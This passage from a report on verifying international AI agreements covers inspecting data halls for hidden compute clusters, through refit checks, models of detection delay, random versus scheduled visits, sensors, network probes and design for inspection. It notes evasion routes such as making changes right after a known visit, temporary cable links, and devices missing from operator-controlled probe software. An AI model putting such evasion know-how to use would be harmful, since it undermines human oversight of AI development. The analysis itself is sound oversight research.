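| Replacing a transformer | Loss measurement, meter calibration, seals on its wiring | Room dimensions, network topology |
| Recabling a tray | Cable counts and fiber lengths | Wall scans, power circuits |

The affected area can extend well beyond the visible work. A technician could push a cable from an opened wall through tens of meters of empty conduit, so inspectors also have to recheck the conduit's far end. When a row of racks comes out, workers can reach the floor under it and the wall behind it for the first time in years, so inspectors scan both in step 4.

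Losing track of who had access can cause serious problems, as gaps in continuity of knowledge at Rokkasho showed. A refit brings dozens of contractors into a hall, along with pallets and dust sheets that may block the cameras. Inspectors could move the cameras before work starts and count equipment at the entrance. If the refit replaces sixteen racks, for example, they should count sixteen new racks coming in and sixteen old ones leaving.

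Repeat scans, like those at Onkalo, would show whether a wall had moved since the last version. Inspectors should also compare each scan with the first reference model. Otherwise an operator could move a partition a little at each refit and always stay within the tolerance.

### How long an unannounced change could last

Now suppose the operator makes a lasting change without telling anyone. Inspectors visit every T days, and each visit has the same chance q of finding the change. If the change happens at a random moment between visits, the next visit is T/2 days away on average. The average number of visits needed to find the change is 1/q, so after the first visit inspectors need another 1/q − 1 visits on average, each T days apart. The expected time to detection is

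T/2 + T × (1/q − 1) = T × (1/q − 1/2)

With a visit every 90 days and a 60 percent chance of detection at each visit, the change goes undetected for an average of 90 × (1.667 − 0.5), or 105 days. Some delays are much longer, as the change has a 6.4 percent chance of going undetected through three visits.

The formula assumes that visits are independent, so it overstates how well inspections catch changes that the same instrument would miss every time. It also leaves out the time inspectors need to confirm a finding. *Imperfect inspection games over time* models a similar problem and treats the inspector's loss as proportional to the delay. For a hidden cluster, the harm could grow less evenly, because most of a training run's value may come only when it finishes.

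Random timing is the easiest assumption for an operator to violate. An operator who knows the schedule can make the change just after a visit, which raises the expected detection time to T/q, or 150 days. The undeclared piping change at Fordow followed this pattern. According to the IAEA's *Cascade Interconnection Change at Fordow* (2023), Iran made the change on 16 January, later on the same day as an unannounced inspection, and inspectors found it on their next unannounced visit five days later. By 25 January, they had received an updated questionnaire and checked the new arrangement on site.

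Completely random visits that average 90 days apart also give an expected time of 150 days, whenever the operator acts. Their advantage is against temporary changes. If an operator connects a hidden cluster for 60 days and then removes the cable, visits on a known 90-day schedule can miss it every time. Random visits would have a 33 percent chance of finding it:

1 − e^(−0.6 × 60/90) = 0.33

Inspectors should avoid making exactly one surprise visit per quarter. After an early visit, the operator would know that nobody was coming for the rest of the quarter. In the worst case the next visit would be 135 days away on average, and the expected time to detection would rise to 195 days.

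The IAEA's standard agreement already allows the agency to make some routine inspections at random and without notice. Data-center operators might resist unannounced inspections because of security checks and confidential work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a framework for AI audits whose strictest level includes short-notice inspections, continuous monitoring and destructive hardware tests. The framework's developers think that level is not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

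### What continuous sensors add

Cameras and sensors can reduce the detection delay much more than extra visits. If they have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change within a day, and the rest are left to the 90-day visits, the expected delay falls from 105 days to about 22. This again assumes independence, and a camera aimed at the racks would not help detect a cable hidden under the floor.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says inspectors would probably install their own cameras and focus them on the chips. Baker and colleagues also propose using cameras to protect the verification equipment from tampering. Layout checks would also need views of doors, cable entries and the taps.

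Network probes can also detect some changes to the cabling. In OpenAI's clusters, programs on the servers together probe every link once a millisecond. Each probe follows a fixed route to a switch and back, so the results show which link has failed. If someone unplugged a declared cable to insert another device, the probes would record the interruption. But links in these networks drop out constantly, and inspectors could not investigate every case, so they might set an alarm only for links on the monitored boundary. The probes also can't find an extra cable that hasn't been entered in the software, and the operator controls the software.

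### Staff time and disruption

Published working speeds allow a rough comparison of inspection schedules for the hypothetical hall. The detection chances are assumptions, because nobody appears to have measured them in a data hall.

| Schedule | Inspector hours a year | Assumed chance per visit | Expected time to detection | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full check once a year | 810 | 90% | 223 days | Staff unplug every link and switch off every feed in turn |
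| Partial check every 90 days | 260 | 60% | 105 days | Inspectors open trays and trace cables |
| Short visit every 30 days | 190 | 30% | 85 days | Staff escort two inspectors for a day |

The full check includes a tripod scan by two people, radar on every surface, tests of all rack feeds, and reflectometry on all 8,192 links. The partial check consists of the same scan and 200 cables traced by hand. In the short visit, two people spend eight hours scanning with a mobile scanner and checking the change log and a few cables.

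Monthly visits match the 105 days of the quarterly checks even if each visit has only a 25 percent chance of detection. But they would never find a conduit that only radar can detect. A good compromise is to visit often and save the slow tests for refits, when the affected machines are already off. Over a five-year replacement cycle, inspectors could examine nearly every rack position while it was empty.

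The hours exclude travel, preparation and reports, which could easily double them. In 2023 the IAEA's inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days on more than 3,000 activities, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That averages about 4.7 days per activity, though the figures cover every kind of nuclear inspection.

Continuous human presence takes far more labor. Keeping one inspector at one entrance around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, the work of about five full-time staff. If 20 halls on a campus share that entrance, this comes to 438 hours per hall.

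### Designing halls for inspection

Operators can shorten all of these visits by planning for them before construction. The IAEA's experience with safeguards by design suggests that small fittings are worth including early. *Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design* (Whitlock, 2024) lists wall brackets, penetrations, conduits, instrument cabinets and places to attach seals. These cost little in an early design but can be expensive to add once the design is final. Good placement also reduces accidents, such as a worker blocking a camera or breaking a seal, that would bring inspectors back to investigate.

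Operators refuel Canada's CANDU reactors while they are running, and inspectors can't reach the fuel until it arrives in a storage pool. From the late 1970s, the standard design therefore included monitors that detect fuel leaving the core and count the bundles. Data-center companies also build the same hall many times, so they too could develop one inspectable design and reuse it.

Whitlock also describes a hypothetical buyer of a spent-fuel store who includes safeguards in the request for bids. Data-center operators could do the same in their construction contracts, which would avoid the contract problem at Rokkasho. Under new European Union rules, the operator of a large new nuclear installation must send a preliminary declaration as soon as it has defined the main design options. The European Commission (2025) says the rules also cover safeguards by design for major modifications of certain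 complex installations.

For a data hall, the most useful features would be fairly ordinary:

- Open cable trays at a height inspectors can reach, with one layer of cable where possible.
- Conduits on the surface of walls, with removable covers at each bend.
- A single entry point for all outside links, with room for taps and seals.
- The same label on a port, its cable and its entry in the declaration.
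- Fixed targets on structural columns for aligning scans.
- Permanent connection points for load banks and inspectors' meters.

Permanent test points would let inspectors repeat a measurement under the same conditions years later. Johnson and Ehinger recommend permanent calibration systems for tanks at reprocessing plants for the same reason.

An empty strip along the walls would also make scanning much easier. In the hypothetical hall, a strip half a meter wide around the room would take up 89 square meters, about 5 percent of the floor. Most operators already need some of that space for maintenance.

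Labels save time, but the operator prints them, so inspectors would still have to test whether a cable marked "leaf 7, port 66" ends there. A technician can add a cable to an open tray in minutes, so open trays suit a hall with frequent visits or good cameras. Where inspectors come only once a year, a sealed conduit may be safer for the few links that cross the monitored boundary, though it takes longer to check.
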